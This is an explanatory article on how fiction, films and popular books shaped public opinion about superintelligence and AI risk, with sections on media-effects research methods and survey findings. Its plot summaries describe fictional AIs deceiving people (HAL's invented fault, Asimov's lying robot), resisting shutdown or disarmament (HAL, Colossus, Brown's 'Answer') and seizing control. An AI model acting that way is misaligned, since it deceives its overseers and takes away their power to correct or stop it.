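# How popular books, talks and fiction have shaped public views of superintelligence and AI risk

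## Frames, stories and how their effects are measured

Films, novels, bestselling books and recorded talks introduced large audiences to thinking machines long before most people had used one. Some of these works show machines as helpers or companions, others as rivals that their makers can no longer control. In recent decades, non-fiction writers have claimed that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end human life. Scholars and commentators disagree about how these works affected public opinion. Some say people learned to fear AI from films. Others hold the distraction hypothesis, that talk of AI causing extinction draws attention away from harms AI does now.

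Disputes about a work's influence often confuse how many people it reached with whether it changed their minds or whether its claims were true. A film can reach a hundred million people without changing their opinions, while a pamphlet can persuade most of its two hundred readers. The number of people a work reaches or persuades does not show whether its claims about machines are true.

### Basic terms

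A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. This definition follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, which leaves open how anyone might build one. A program that beats every human at chess but can do nothing else is not a superintelligence.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe loss of humanity's power over its future. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom excluded a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years because humanity could eventually recover from them, horrible as both would be. A poll question that mentions only extinction covers only part of this definition.

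Alignment means getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend. Many warnings about superintelligence are that alignment will fail, leaving a very capable machine pursuing the wrong goal.

Intelligence concerns what a system can do, while consciousness concerns whether it has experiences. A system might design medicines better than any chemist without having any experiences, and a mouse presumably has experiences but can't design medicines. Perceived consciousness is people's belief that an AI has experiences, whether or not it does, so fiction can change it without any change in the AI itself.

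### Four routes from a work to an opinion

A work may change which issues people think about, an effect researchers call agenda-setting. In *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, McCombs and Shaw interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 US presidential campaign and asked each to name the key issues, regardless of what the candidates were saying. They also sorted the political news reaching the town into categories. The correlation between the weight the press gave the main issues and the weight voters gave them was 0.967, where 1 would be a perfect match. McCombs and Shaw acknowledged that this did not prove that the press had influenced voters. Editors might instead print what readers already care about, though McCombs and Shaw thought this less likely because five of the nine outlets were national and none of the others was based in Chapel Hill.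 The figure also compares the press as a whole with the voters as a group, so it cannot show that any one reader's priorities followed the news. Agenda-setting on AI would occur if, after a month of headlines about a killer-robot film, more people named AI as something the government should deal with, even if they liked it no less than before.

Framing affects *how* people think about a subject once they are thinking about it. A frame is the aspect of a subject that a message selects and stresses. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, wrote that frames can define a problem, identify its cause, make a moral judgement and recommend a remedy. His main example is an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the first programme was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it. When it was described as leaving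 400 people to die, which is the same outcome, 22% did. That difference is a framing effect, meaning a difference in opinion between people shown one presentation of a subject and comparable people shown another or none. Both descriptions were accurate, so a frame can change opinions substantially without being false. Writers on AI can similarly describe the same chatbot as a tutor for every child or as an experiment on every child.

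However, audiences do not simply absorb the frames in current news, and evidently draw on other sources too. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) examined two frames common in technology news. The "social progress" frame presents AI as a way to solve problems and improve life, and the "Pandora's box" frame presents it as a source of catastrophe or lost control. Of 114 American news stories from 2020, 55% contained the social progress frame and 33% the Pandora's box frame. But when the researchers asked a national sample for the first thing that came to mind about AI, 13% gave a Pandora's box answer and 9% a social progress one.

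Stories may persuade people by absorbing them. A viewer who spends two hours hoping that a robot will escape its makers, for example, may come out readier to believe that machines can suffer. In 1993 the cognitive psychologist Richard Gerrig compared being deep in a story to travel and called it "transportation". Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, then developed a scale to measure this state, in which imagery, emotion and attention all focus on the story. In an experiment with 97 people, those who were more absorbed held beliefs closer to the story's. Researchers usually measure transportation by self-report. In the questionnaire that Green and Appel (2024) describe in *Narrative Transportation*, people rate statements such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it" from 1 to 7. Green and Appel note that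 a reader whose own experience contradicts a story may become critical and stop being absorbed, so deep absorption may partly be a sign of prior agreement rather than a cause of it.

Stories shape views most slowly through long exposure to repeated images, an effect media scholars call cultivation. Cultivation researchers treat television as a whole, whereas most earlier studies looked for the effect of single messages or genres, as the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Audience Research* explains. After thirty years of watching red-eyed machines hunt people on screen, someone may expect real robots to be hostile without being able to name a film. This is hard to test because no researcher can assign half a sample to thirty years without television. In one experiment, pictures of film robots did not by themselves change opinion, but the experiment tested a single viewing and did not measure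 long exposure.

### Sensational and measured framing

Arguments about AI warnings are often about tone, and people mostly use "alarmist" for warnings they reject. A useful definition of tone therefore relies on features that two readers who disagree about AI could both identify in the text. Sensational framing stresses vivid catastrophe and leaves out conditions, uncertainty or objections, while measured framing includes them.

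| Feature | Sensational | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Stated certainty | "will" | "could", or a probability |
| Vividness | Bodies, flames, named victims | Plain description of the outcome |
| Conditions | None | What would have to happen first |
| Objections | Absent, or mocked | Stated and answered |
| Action asked for | One urgent step, with no costs given | A step tied to the conditions, with its costs |

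A sensational warning might read, "AI will wipe us out, every man, woman and child, unless we shut it down now." A measured version of the same warning might read, "If companies build AI far more capable than people before they can control its aims, it could cause human extinction. Critics think such systems are a long way off, and the case for a costly halt depends partly on whether they are right."

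The second sentence makes a weaker claim, so fewer events would refute it, but its measured tone doesn't otherwise make it more likely to be true. The first writer could still be right if uncontrollable machines are on the way, and the second would be wrong if the whole idea rests on a mistake about how computers work. A drastic demand isn't necessarily sensational either. Someone can argue for a worldwide ban in dry prose and answer every objection.

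Real works are usually mixed. A book with a blunt title may have cautious chapters, for instance. This complicates experiments. If researchers compare the two sentences above and find that the first worries people more, they cannot tell whether the cause is its certainty, its mention of children or its omission of critics. To find out, they would have to change one feature at a time.

### What each kind of evidence can show

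Sales and viewing figures give a rough measure of reach but no information about opinion. They are rough because some copies of a book are never opened and others are shared by several people.

A correlation takes in opinion as well, by comparing people who met a work with people who did not. The difficulty is that people choose what they read. Take an invented town, with invented round numbers, where 1,000 adults live and 200 of them worry about AI. A frightening book on the subject comes out. Of the 200 worried people, 120 buy and read it. Of the 800 others, 80 do. Nobody changes their mind. A pollster who then visits the town finds this:

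| Invented example | Worried | Not worried | Share worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers (200) | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| Non-readers (800) | 80 | 720 | 10% |

Readers are six times as likely to worry as non-readers, and the book had no effect whatever. Worried people bought it.

One remedy is to interview the same people twice. Brewer and colleagues used a survey of 1,936 American adults in March 2020, of whom 1,205 answered again that autumn. They tested whether news habits in March predicted opinion in the autumn after allowing for opinion in March. People who followed technology news almost daily moved about a third of a point further towards supporting AI, on a five-point scale, than people who seldom followed it. This method would give the correct answer in the invented town, because neither the worried readers nor the worried non-readers there change their views. It is less reliable when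 something unmeasured causes both the news habit and the change in opinion. For example, someone who has just taken a job in computing may start following technology news and also warm to AI. Brewer and colleagues allowed for education, income, party and many other factors, and regard their evidence as relatively strong, but they too call for experiments. They had no earlier measurement for the frames that people named in March, and concede that they cannot tell whether those frames were reasons for people's opinions or rationalisations of them.

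In a pre/post survey, researchers ask the same questions before and after an event, such as a talk or a film's release. In the town, the survey would correctly show 20% worried both before and after the book. But if a driverless bus hit a crowd in the same month and 100 more people began to worry, the figure would rise to 30%. Without a control group, researchers couldn't tell whether the accident or the book caused the increase.

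Survey experiments deal with both difficulties by randomly assigning what people see. Researchers can then read differences between the groups as effects of the message, plus some random noise, according to *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide from EGAP, a network of political scientists. Suppose that before the book goes on sale, a researcher gives it to 500 of the town's adults, chosen at random, and nothing to the other 500. About 20% of each group worried beforehand. If the book changes nobody's mind, that share will rise to about 30% in both groups if the bus crashes and stay at about 20% in both if it doesn't, so the gap between the groups will be near zero either way. With 20% worried in each group, the standard error of the gap is √(0.2 × 0.8/500 + 0.2 × 0.8/500), or about 2.5 percentage points, so chance alone will often put the groups three or four points apart.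 An experiment of that size could easily miss a real effect of two points.

Many researchers also ask the question before the message as well as after it, which makes their estimates of its effect more precise. People may repeat their first answer to look consistent, but Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) largely dismissed that worry and recommended the design whenever possible. A later working paper, *repeated measure designs in survey experiments*, points out that they based this conclusion on six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly professional survey-takers.

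Survey experiments give stronger evidence about what causes a change in opinion, but they tend to be less like the way people ordinarily encounter ideas. Respondents are paid to read a paragraph and answer questions minutes later. The effect may be larger or smaller for someone who spends a week with a book, argues about it with others and then sees a hostile review.

Interviews and focus groups come closer to that experience. They can show which films people mention unprompted, what reasons they give and where they are confused, much of which no one would have thought to ask about in a questionnaire. But thirty interviews cannot establish how common a view is, and a person's account of why they fear robots may be a guess. Entman adds that one talkative member can lead a focus group, and that an interviewer can suggest the interpretation that the researcher then reports.

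### Wording and the wish to please

All of these methods except counting sales depend on questions, and small changes in a question can change the answers. In *An Unclear Gap*, Roush and Sood (2026) asked Americans to rate the same small falls in unemployment and inflation, mentioning President Obama in some cases and the Republican Congress in others. People rated the figures 5 to 10 points lower on a 100-point scale when the question named the party they opposed. Answers to a question about AI that mentions a famous executive may likewise reflect feelings about the executive.

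Kelley, Yang and colleagues (*Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, 2021) gave some respondents a definition of AI and others none in a pilot for their eight-country survey, and the two groups' later answers were similar.

Which judgement a survey question asks for also matters. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, had 1,100 people in Germany rate statements about AI's next decade separately for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. Across the statements, risk and benefit together accounted for nearly all the variation in value, and likelihood had no significant relation to it. The study did not test persuasion, but it suggests that a book could convince readers that superintelligence is coming without making them more hostile to it.

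Respondents may also give the answer the questioner seems to want, which researchers call a demand effect. To test for this, Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five published experiments with more than 12,000 online respondents and told some of them, chosen at random, what the study was trying to find. On average, this did not change the results. When respondents were offered a cash bonus for answering as the researchers expected, results shifted in some single experiments, but the pooled results showed no detectable shift. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in their review *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, also judge the likely impact to be limited.

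Inattention may also explain the 2018 result. In *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, Sood argues that respondents fail to oblige the researcher because they are barely reading. If so, inattention would also weaken the effect of the messages being tested and make a finding of "no effect" harder to interpret. Kelley and colleagues threw out 7.3% of their responses for problems such as impossibly fast completion, nonsense or signs of a bot, but such checks catch only the obvious cases.

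The reassurance also applies to impersonal online surveys. Mummolo and Peterson say that demand effects in laboratory studies come mainly from the subtle cues researchers give when they deal with participants face to face, which doesn't happen in an online survey. A lecturer who asks for a show of hands at the end of a talk is face to face with the audience, and audience members can also see one another's hands.

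## Thinking machines in fiction before 1970

By 1970, novelists, playwrights and magazine writers had described many of the ways people now expect advanced AI to go wrong, although no machine of the time could have carried out their plots. They had written about machines that nobody could switch off, machines that followed orders too literally, and machines so useful that people could no longer live without them.

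The idea of an artificial servant is much older. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) traces it to Homer's *Iliad*, in which the smith-god Hephaestus makes golden maidservants who can think and speak. Medieval scholars such as Roger Bacon were said to have built a bronze head that could answer any question. Those stories tend to end with someone smashing the head, sometimes in terror.

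### Frankenstein, Butler and the first robots

Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) is about a living creature, but the Royal Society treats it as the model for later stories in which human creations rise up against their makers. The student Victor Frankenstein brings a being to life, finds it hideous and runs away. The creature learns to speak by spying on a family, who drive it out when they see it. Wanting company, it asks Victor for a mate. Victor agrees but destroys the half-finished female, because the pair might have children who would threaten "the very existence of the species of man". Bostrom defined this kind of danger as existential risk nearly two centuries later.

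In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, Victor makes a creature stronger and faster than himself, has no plan for what to do with it, and never controls it. Shelley lets both of them argue about who is to blame. Victor regrets his ambition, while the creature, which has murdered several people Victor loved, insists that "misery made me a fiend". Retellings that keep only the murders leave out the creature's side of the argument.

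Samuel Butler extended the threat from one creature to machinery in general. In "Darwin among the Machines", an 1863 letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, he applied Charles Darwin's new theory of evolution to clocks and steam engines. He argued that machines improve far faster than animals because people keep building better ones, and that people are therefore creating their own successors. The machines need no desires for this to happen, since people already fuel, repair and multiply them. Butler expected humans to end up much like dogs and horses, well treated but with no say in their lives. He called for every machine to be destroyed immediately, and wrote that if people found this impossible, it would prove that their servitude had already begun.

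In Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a country has taken this advice. A professor convinced its people that machines would become conscious and supplant them, and after a civil war they scrapped everything invented in the previous 271 years. The professor answers the objection that existing machines show no sign of a mind by saying that a mollusc hasn't much consciousness either, and that machines are advancing much faster than animals. It is hard to say how seriously Butler meant this. *Erewhon* is a satire, but he denied reviewers' claims that the machine chapters mocked Darwin.

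The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's Czech play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, published in 1920. His robots are made of synthetic flesh rather than metal, and he insisted in a letter described in Centauri Dreams' *Robot at 100* (2021) that he had imagined "biological machines". A company makes them and sells them as cheap workers, governments buy them as soldiers, and women stop having children. The robots seem to want nothing until a company scientist, urged by a visitor who pities them, makes some of them more like people. Those robots want to be masters, and their revolt kills everyone except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands.

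The managers had planned to give each country its own kind of robot so that those from different nations would hate one another and never unite, but the robots revolted first. Čapek spreads the blame widely. While the robots surround the factory, the people inside accuse science, the shareholders and themselves, and the commercial director protests that the company only met demand.

### Asimov's rules and how they fail

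Isaac Asimov, an American who published his first robot story in 1940, found this plot tedious. He called the fear that a creation will turn on its creator the "Frankenstein complex". In the introduction to his collection *The Rest of the Robots* (1964), he complained that magazine writers could think of nothing else for robots to do. He argued that engineers would surely build safeguards into robots, just as knives have hilts and electric wires have insulation.

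Asimov's own safeguards were the Three Laws of Robotics, which he first set out in full in the story "Runaround" (1942). The First Law forbids a robot to injure a person or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey people unless an order would break the First. The Third Law requires it to protect itself unless doing so would break either of the other two.

Asimov then wrote many stories about these rules going wrong. In "Runaround", two engineers on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool. They give the order casually, so it has little force, and the manufacturer has strengthened Speedy's instinct for self-protection because he was expensive. He circles the pool at the distance where the order to approach and the danger there balance, while the engineers' protection against the heat runs down. One of them then walks into danger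 so that the First Law will override everything else.

In "Liar!" (1941), a mind-reading robot tells people whatever they want to hear, because it counts hurt feelings as harm. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), the makers of some robots remove the words about inaction from the First Law so that the robots will stop dragging scientists away from mild radiation. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin sees that such a robot could drop a weight above someone, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then decide not to. By "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the computers that manage the world economy have extended the First Law to cover humanity as a whole. They quietly push their opponents out of important jobs, and Calvin approves.

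Asimov's robots mostly want to obey. They become dangerous because they have to interpret words such as "harm" in cases that nobody had thought about. Asimov blames careless orders and tampering with the rules more than the ambition to build robots. His plots are mostly about why it is difficult to make robots safe with rules like the Three Laws, although people sometimes cite the laws as a ready-made safety scheme.

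### Machines without an off switch

In "Answer" (1954), Fredric Brown rejected the obvious idea that people could unplug a dangerous machine. The story fills a single typewritten page, according to Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* A man solders the last connection between all the computers in the universe, and somebody asks the new machine whether there is a God. It replies that there is now, and when the man lunges for the switch, a bolt of lightning fuses it.

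In *Colossus* (1966), by the British novelist D. F. Jones, a North American government hands its nuclear missiles to a computer, reasoning that a machine will not panic. The designers seal the computer away with its own power supply to prevent sabotage, but this also prevents them from interfering with it. Colossus discovers that the Soviet Union has built a similar machine and demands a link to it. When the two governments cut the link, both computers launch missiles until the governments restore it. The scientists then try to disarm the missiles secretly during routine maintenance, but Colossus catches them.

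Colossus's makers told it to prevent war, and it concludes that the reliable way to do so is to rule. In current terms, this is a failure of alignment. Jones blames the politicians and scientists, who gave up the power to change their minds because they thought this would make them safer.

### Good's intelligence explosion

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, said in a 1951 lecture that we should at some stage expect machines to take control "in the way that is mentioned in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*". Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes another warning from Turing that year. Turing thought that even if people kept thinking machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", humans, as a species, should feel greatly humbled.

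The mathematician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Turing during the Second World War, turned this unease into an argument. He developed it from talks he gave in 1962 and 1963 and published it in 1965 as *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It runs as follows:

1. An "ultraintelligent" machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
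2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. People would never need to invent anything else, provided that the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good thought it curious that people so seldom raised this point outside science fiction, which he said was sometimes worth taking seriously. His paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, although in a 1959 lecture he had said the result might be either utopia or extermination. When Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, quotes the passage in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he stops just before the condition about docility.

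The argument is weakest where it moves from better machines to an intelligence explosion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first machine has an ability of 100 and successive redesigns add 50, then 25, then 12.5, and so on. Each machine is better than the one that designed it, but none reaches 200. If each redesign instead raised ability by 50 percent, the tenth would bring it to more than 5,700. Both cases are consistent with Good's premises, which also leave open how long each redesign would take. Yudkowsky takes the possibility of an explosion very seriously, but he too treats the returns from reinvesting intelligence as an open problem.

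I. J. Good defines the first ultraintelligent machine as already far more intelligent than any person, so the claim that machines would leave people behind does not depend on an intelligence explosion. The practical questions are therefore whether anyone can build such a machine and whether it will be docile. Vernor Vinge and Nick Bostrom later brought Good's argument to a much wider public.

### Advice to Stanley Kubrick

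Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), which he wrote with the novelist Arthur C. Clarke, showed a mass audience a dangerous computer. HAL 9000 runs a spaceship bound for Jupiter and knows the purpose of the mission, which has been kept from the two astronauts on duty. HAL reports a fault that doesn't exist and blames human error. When the astronauts plan to disconnect him, he kills everyone aboard except one astronaut, who shuts him down. The film leaves HAL's motive open, but Clarke's novel attributes the breakdown to contradictory demands, since HAL had to report truthfully to the crew while keeping a secret from them. The robot Speedy in Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround" (1942) also malfunctions because of conflicting demands.

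Kubrick consulted Marvin Minsky, one of the pioneers of AI research. In an interview recorded in 2011, Web of Stories' *Advising Stanley Kubrick on 2001*, Minsky recalled that Kubrick first came to ask about computer graphics and later invited him to the studio. Kubrick told him almost nothing about the story, but asked whether computers would speak coherently by 2001. Minsky said their voices would be very good, but he doubted they would understand much of what they said.

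The journalist Jeremy Bernstein gave a more optimistic account while Kubrick was still making the film. In an extract on the blog Afflictor, he wrote that Kubrick had asked Minsky whether computers were likely to be able to do what he planned for the film by 2001, and was pleased to learn that they were. Minsky gave his own account more than forty years later, when he knew how speech technology had developed, and Bernstein may have had only Kubrick's word for what Minsky told him.

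In both accounts, the advice was about what computers would be able to do. History Hit's *The Legacy of Hal 9000* credits Minsky with HAL's design and behaviour, which is hard to reconcile with his memory that Kubrick kept the plot from him. History Hit also lists Good as an adviser, but what he told Kubrick is much less clear. The involvement of two distinguished scientists shows that Kubrick took care over HAL, but not that either of them expected a real computer to kill its crew.

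### Four hopes and four fears

*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) sorts the hopes and fears found in 300 works of fiction and non-fiction into four pairs. The hopes build on one another. People want to stay alive (immortality), then to be free of work (ease), then to enjoy their free time (gratification), and finally to have the power to protect all of this (dominance).

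Each hope comes with a related fear. Someone who extends their life with machinery may stop being human (inhumanity). People who no longer have to work may find that nobody needs them (obsolescence). Machines that satisfy every desire may leave people no longer needing one another (alienation), and a powerful weapon may turn on its owner (uprising).

*Colossus* fits the last pair almost perfectly. *R.U.R.* moves from ease to obsolescence and then to uprising. E. T. A. Hoffmann's story "The Sandman" (1816) is an early case of gratification gone wrong, in which a young man falls in love with a woman who turns out to be an automaton, and loses his mind.

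Cave and Dihal see control as the link between each hope and its fear. Dihal explains in a lecture summary that machines need humanlike qualities to fulfil our hopes, and that the same qualities would allow them to refuse. This is a convincing reading of Čapek, but it fits Butler badly, since his machines take over without refusing anything. Other readers could sort the same 300 works differently under another interpretation.

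Grim plots are also weak evidence of what their writers expected. The Royal Society's report points out that storytelling favours conflict, and that a world in which nothing goes wrong makes a dull story. The report also gives an early version of the distraction hypothesis, warning that implausible AI and humanoid robots could overshadow present problems such as bias and loss of privacy. It bases this warning on workshop discussions and the history of other technologies, not on experiments with readers or viewers.

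### Putting the stories to the public

*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) surveyed the British public about all eight ideas, using 1,078 members of an online panel and weighting their answers to match the UK population. Only the 85% who had heard of AI answered the main questions. They rated their feelings about each idea from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited). The researchers counted scores of 1 to 3 as concern and 8 to 10 as excitement, and grouped scores on a similar likelihood scale the same way.

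| Idea, as put to respondents in brief | Had heard of it | Excited | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality: medicine lets us live forever | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% |
| Inhumanity: we become more machine than human | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% |
| Ease: computers make daily life easier | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| Obsolescence: machines replace the need for people | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% |
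| Gratification: AI becomes the perfect friend | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% |
| Alienation: we prefer AI company to human company | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% |
| Dominance: smarter weapons strengthen our military | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% |
| Uprising: computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% |

Concern outweighed excitement for six of the eight ideas, including two that the researchers had classed as hopes: the perfect friend and smarter weapons. They conclude that in some places a majority sees downsides even in apparently utopian portrayals, but their figures for those two hopes are 30% and 34%.

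The wording also affects what the numbers mean. The "uprising" question was about computers becoming more powerful than people and did not mention revolt, so someone could have recognised the idea without having heard a story like *R.U.R.* The researchers admit that mentioning relationships in both obsolescence and alienation blurred the two. "Live forever" is a far more extreme promise than "easier", which may explain part of the gap in likelihood between immortality and ease.

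The survey gives little evidence of where people got these ideas. Of the 622 people who answered a question about how they would describe AI to a friend, a quarter mentioned robots but only 14 people mentioned fiction, and every title named was a film or television series. Respondents with lower incomes and less education were less likely to have heard of the uprising idea (39%, against 47% of the others). This surprised the researchers, because British tabloids often illustrate AI stories with pictures from *The Terminator*.

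ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*, which covers a later survey by King's College London, also reports strong concern about jobs. The two surveys asked different questions, so comparing them doesn't show whether British opinion has changed.

### Outside the English-speaking world

Cave and Dihal drew their scheme mainly from English-language works, and they warn against extending the British results to other countries. Writers elsewhere have imagined other outcomes. One example is Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV*, a Polish work from after this period. Its military supercomputer has much the same job as Colossus but, rather than keep the missiles as Colossus does, it stops helping people to win wars because it considers war illogical, as Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence in fiction* notes.

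Scholars have written most about the contrast with Japan. According to the Royal Society, Japanese fiction also tends to give AI a body, but more often makes it a friend or a tool than a servant or slave. Astro Boy, the robot hero of a comic that ran from 1952 to 1968, is friendly, and Tetsujin-28, from a 1956 comic, is a giant robot that acts only by remote control. The British press uses the Terminator to illustrate intelligent machines, while the usual Japanese figure is Doraemon, a plump blue robot cat.

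Attitudes seem to differ in the same direction. Cave and colleagues cite evidence that people in Japan and South Korea are much more positive about having an AI as a friend, and Kelley and colleagues mention a 2019 world poll that found more favourable views of AI in Asia than in Western countries. These are only correlations between countries, so they don't show that the robot cat comics caused the difference. Long experience with factory robots, or older beliefs about objects and spirits, could have shaped both the comics and the opinions. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) still described the literature on how people outside the English-speaking world imagine AI as sparse.

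## Robot films and what watching them does to opinion

In James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984), the American military entrusts its defences to a computer network called Skynet, which decides that all people are a threat and starts a nuclear war. When the survivors start winning, the machines send a robot disguised as a man back to 1984 to murder the human leader's mother before he is born. The robot's metal skeleton and glowing red eyes make a much better newspaper picture than the sealed computer installation in *Colossus*.

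*The Terminator*, which commentators often say taught the public to fear AI, may have spread that fear but cannot have started it, because Butler and Čapek had expressed it long before. Researchers disagree about how much such films affect opinion. Some think crude, negative portrayals have a strong and direct effect on the public, according to Vicsek and Pinter's *Envisioning AI futures* (2026). But Jenny Kitzinger found in British research on biotechnology that most people did not treat science fiction films as a simple guide to what would happen.

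When Brewer and colleagues asked people what came to mind when they thought of AI, only 35 respondents, just under 2%, named *The Terminator* or Skynet. Amazon's Alexa came up 45 times. About one respondent in ten mentioned any science fiction, and those who did were no more hostile to AI than the rest. Regular viewers of science fiction were also no more likely than others to describe AI as a catastrophe waiting to happen. However, the answers were mostly a word or two long, and some of the 554 people who wrote something about robots may well have been picturing the ones in Cameron's film.

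### The "killer robots" label

Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without a person making each decision. Campaigners who want a treaty against them call them "killer robots", and in 2013 Gregory McNeal wrote in *Forbes* that the campaigners were using scare tactics. The political scientist Charli Carpenter pointed out that this accusation makes sense only if the name frightens people. She tested whether it does in a survey of 1,000 Americans the same year, which she described on the blog Duck of Minerva. Half answered a question worded in dry military language, and the other half answered one about "lethal robots". Another question, about a campaign to ban the weapons, used "fully autonomous weapons" for half the respondents and "killer robots" for the other half.

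The wording made almost no difference. Whichever name the question used, nearly 40% of respondents strongly opposed the weapons, and a majority supported the idea of a campaign to ban them. With 500 people in each group, Carpenter could have missed a small effect but probably not a large one. She added that campaigners had told her the label was always more about getting journalists' attention, and that it seemed to have worked for that purpose.

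Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young then studied the effect of the films themselves. They published the results in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2018 and summarised them for Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for general readers. They were responding partly to the writer Ed Finn, who had argued in the *New York Times* that stories about killer robots are a dangerous way to think about AI because they influence people's decisions. Young and Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which of a list of popular science fiction films and series they had seen. Half got the list before the questions about autonomous weapons, so that they had films on their minds when they gave their opinions, and half got it afterwards. The researchers also tested the "killer robots" label again.

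Neither the label nor the order of the questions had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, especially if they got the list of films first, but this pattern appeared only among the most devoted viewers. Young and Carpenter call it a strong effect among science fiction fans.

That description is stronger than the study's design supports. The study randomized the order of the questions but not who had watched the films. According to openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*, opposition to autonomous weapons is most concentrated among the highly educated, the well informed and the military. If well-informed people also watch more science fiction, the films would look influential even if they had no effect on opinion. People who already distrust military technology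 may also enjoy seeing it go wrong on screen.

The order of the questions was random, so the list may have caused the extra opposition among fans who got it first. But that would be an effect of reminding fans about films they saw long ago, and it doesn't measure how the films affected them at the time. The list may have brought Skynet to mind, or it may have revealed what the researchers were interested in. The most devoted fans were also a small part of the sample, so estimates for them are unreliable.

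The lack of an effect on everyone else calls for equal caution. By the time of the survey, *The Terminator* had been famous for more than thirty years. If it had made the whole country slightly more hostile to military robots in the 1980s, both halves of the sample would have shared that hostility, and the experiment would have shown no difference between them. Young and Carpenter therefore have good evidence that a label or a quick reminder adds little to what most people already think, but much weaker evidence about where those opinions came from. The respondents' own explanations do count against the films' influence, since few mentioned science fiction when explaining their fears and most gave moral or tactical reasons for not letting machines decide whom to kill.

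### Film robots as illustrations

In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) tested pictures of film robots in an experiment that was part of the first round of Brewer and colleagues' survey. All participants read a short definition of AI. They were then randomly assigned to read a sentence about social progress (AI can make people safer and solve many of the world's problems), a sentence from the Pandora's box frame (AI brings many dangers and could end humanity), both or neither.

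The researchers also randomly assigned the pictures that came with the text. Some people saw an Amazon Echo and the logo of Apple's Siri, some saw two friendly-looking real robots, and some saw no pictures. The rest saw the Skynet logo with a Terminator, and Ultron, the murderous AI from *Avengers: Age of Ultron*. Everyone then answered three questions about developing, funding and banning AI, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 (strong opposition) to 4 (strong support).

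| Sentence shown | Average support for AI |
|---|---|
| Social progress | 2.59 |
| Both | 2.55 |
| Neither | 2.50 |
| Pandora's box | 2.41 |

People who read the hopeful sentence supported AI more than people who read the frightening one, but the gap was less than a fifth of a point. Neither group differed significantly from people who read no extra sentence. The experiment shows that a frame can move opinion a little, but not that the frightening sentence made anyone more hostile to AI.

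The pictures had no significant effect by themselves but did seem to matter in combination with the text. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who saw Alexa and Siri with the hopeful sentence, and lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw Skynet and Ultron with the frightening one. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that a sentence about danger helped people interpret a picture of a Terminator. That is plausible, but the effect of the combination was small, and comparing the highest and lowest of sixteen groups, with about 120 people in each, tends to exaggerate the difference.

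Unlike these respondents, newspaper readers may see such pictures again and again. Critics have complained for years that editors illustrate every story about AI with a robot. The campaign group Better Images of AI and others argue that these pictures misrepresent the technology and hide the people responsible for it. *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, by Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues, tests the complaint about robots against 818 pictures from articles on AI in six German quality newspapers and magazines. Some were published in 2019 and the rest in the year after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022.

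People were the most common subject in both periods, at about 45% of everything shown, and were usually the scientists, managers or artists in the story. Robots fell from 16% to 7%, while computers rose from 9% to 13%. Only 8% of the pictures with articles about generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, showed a robot. The researchers think that journalists who had used ChatGPT may have stopped imagining AI as a humanlike machine. But coverage of AI grew so fast that the number of robots pictured in these publications roughly doubled, from about 35 to 67, and nearly all of the later ones had a human shape.

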